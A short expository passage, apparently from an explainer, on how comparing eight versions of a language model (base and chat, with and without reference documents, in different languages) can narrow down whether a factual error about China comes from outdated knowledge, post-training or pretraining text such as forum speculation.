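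Comparing the eight versions can rule out some causes. An error that disappears when the model is given the documents probably came from outdated knowledge, and one that appears only in the chat model points to post-training. The best reason to suspect pretraining text would be an error that appears in the base model in English, is specific to China, and persists when the documents are provided. To find out whether forum speculation caused the error, researchers would have to ask the same 100 questions of models trained with and without it.
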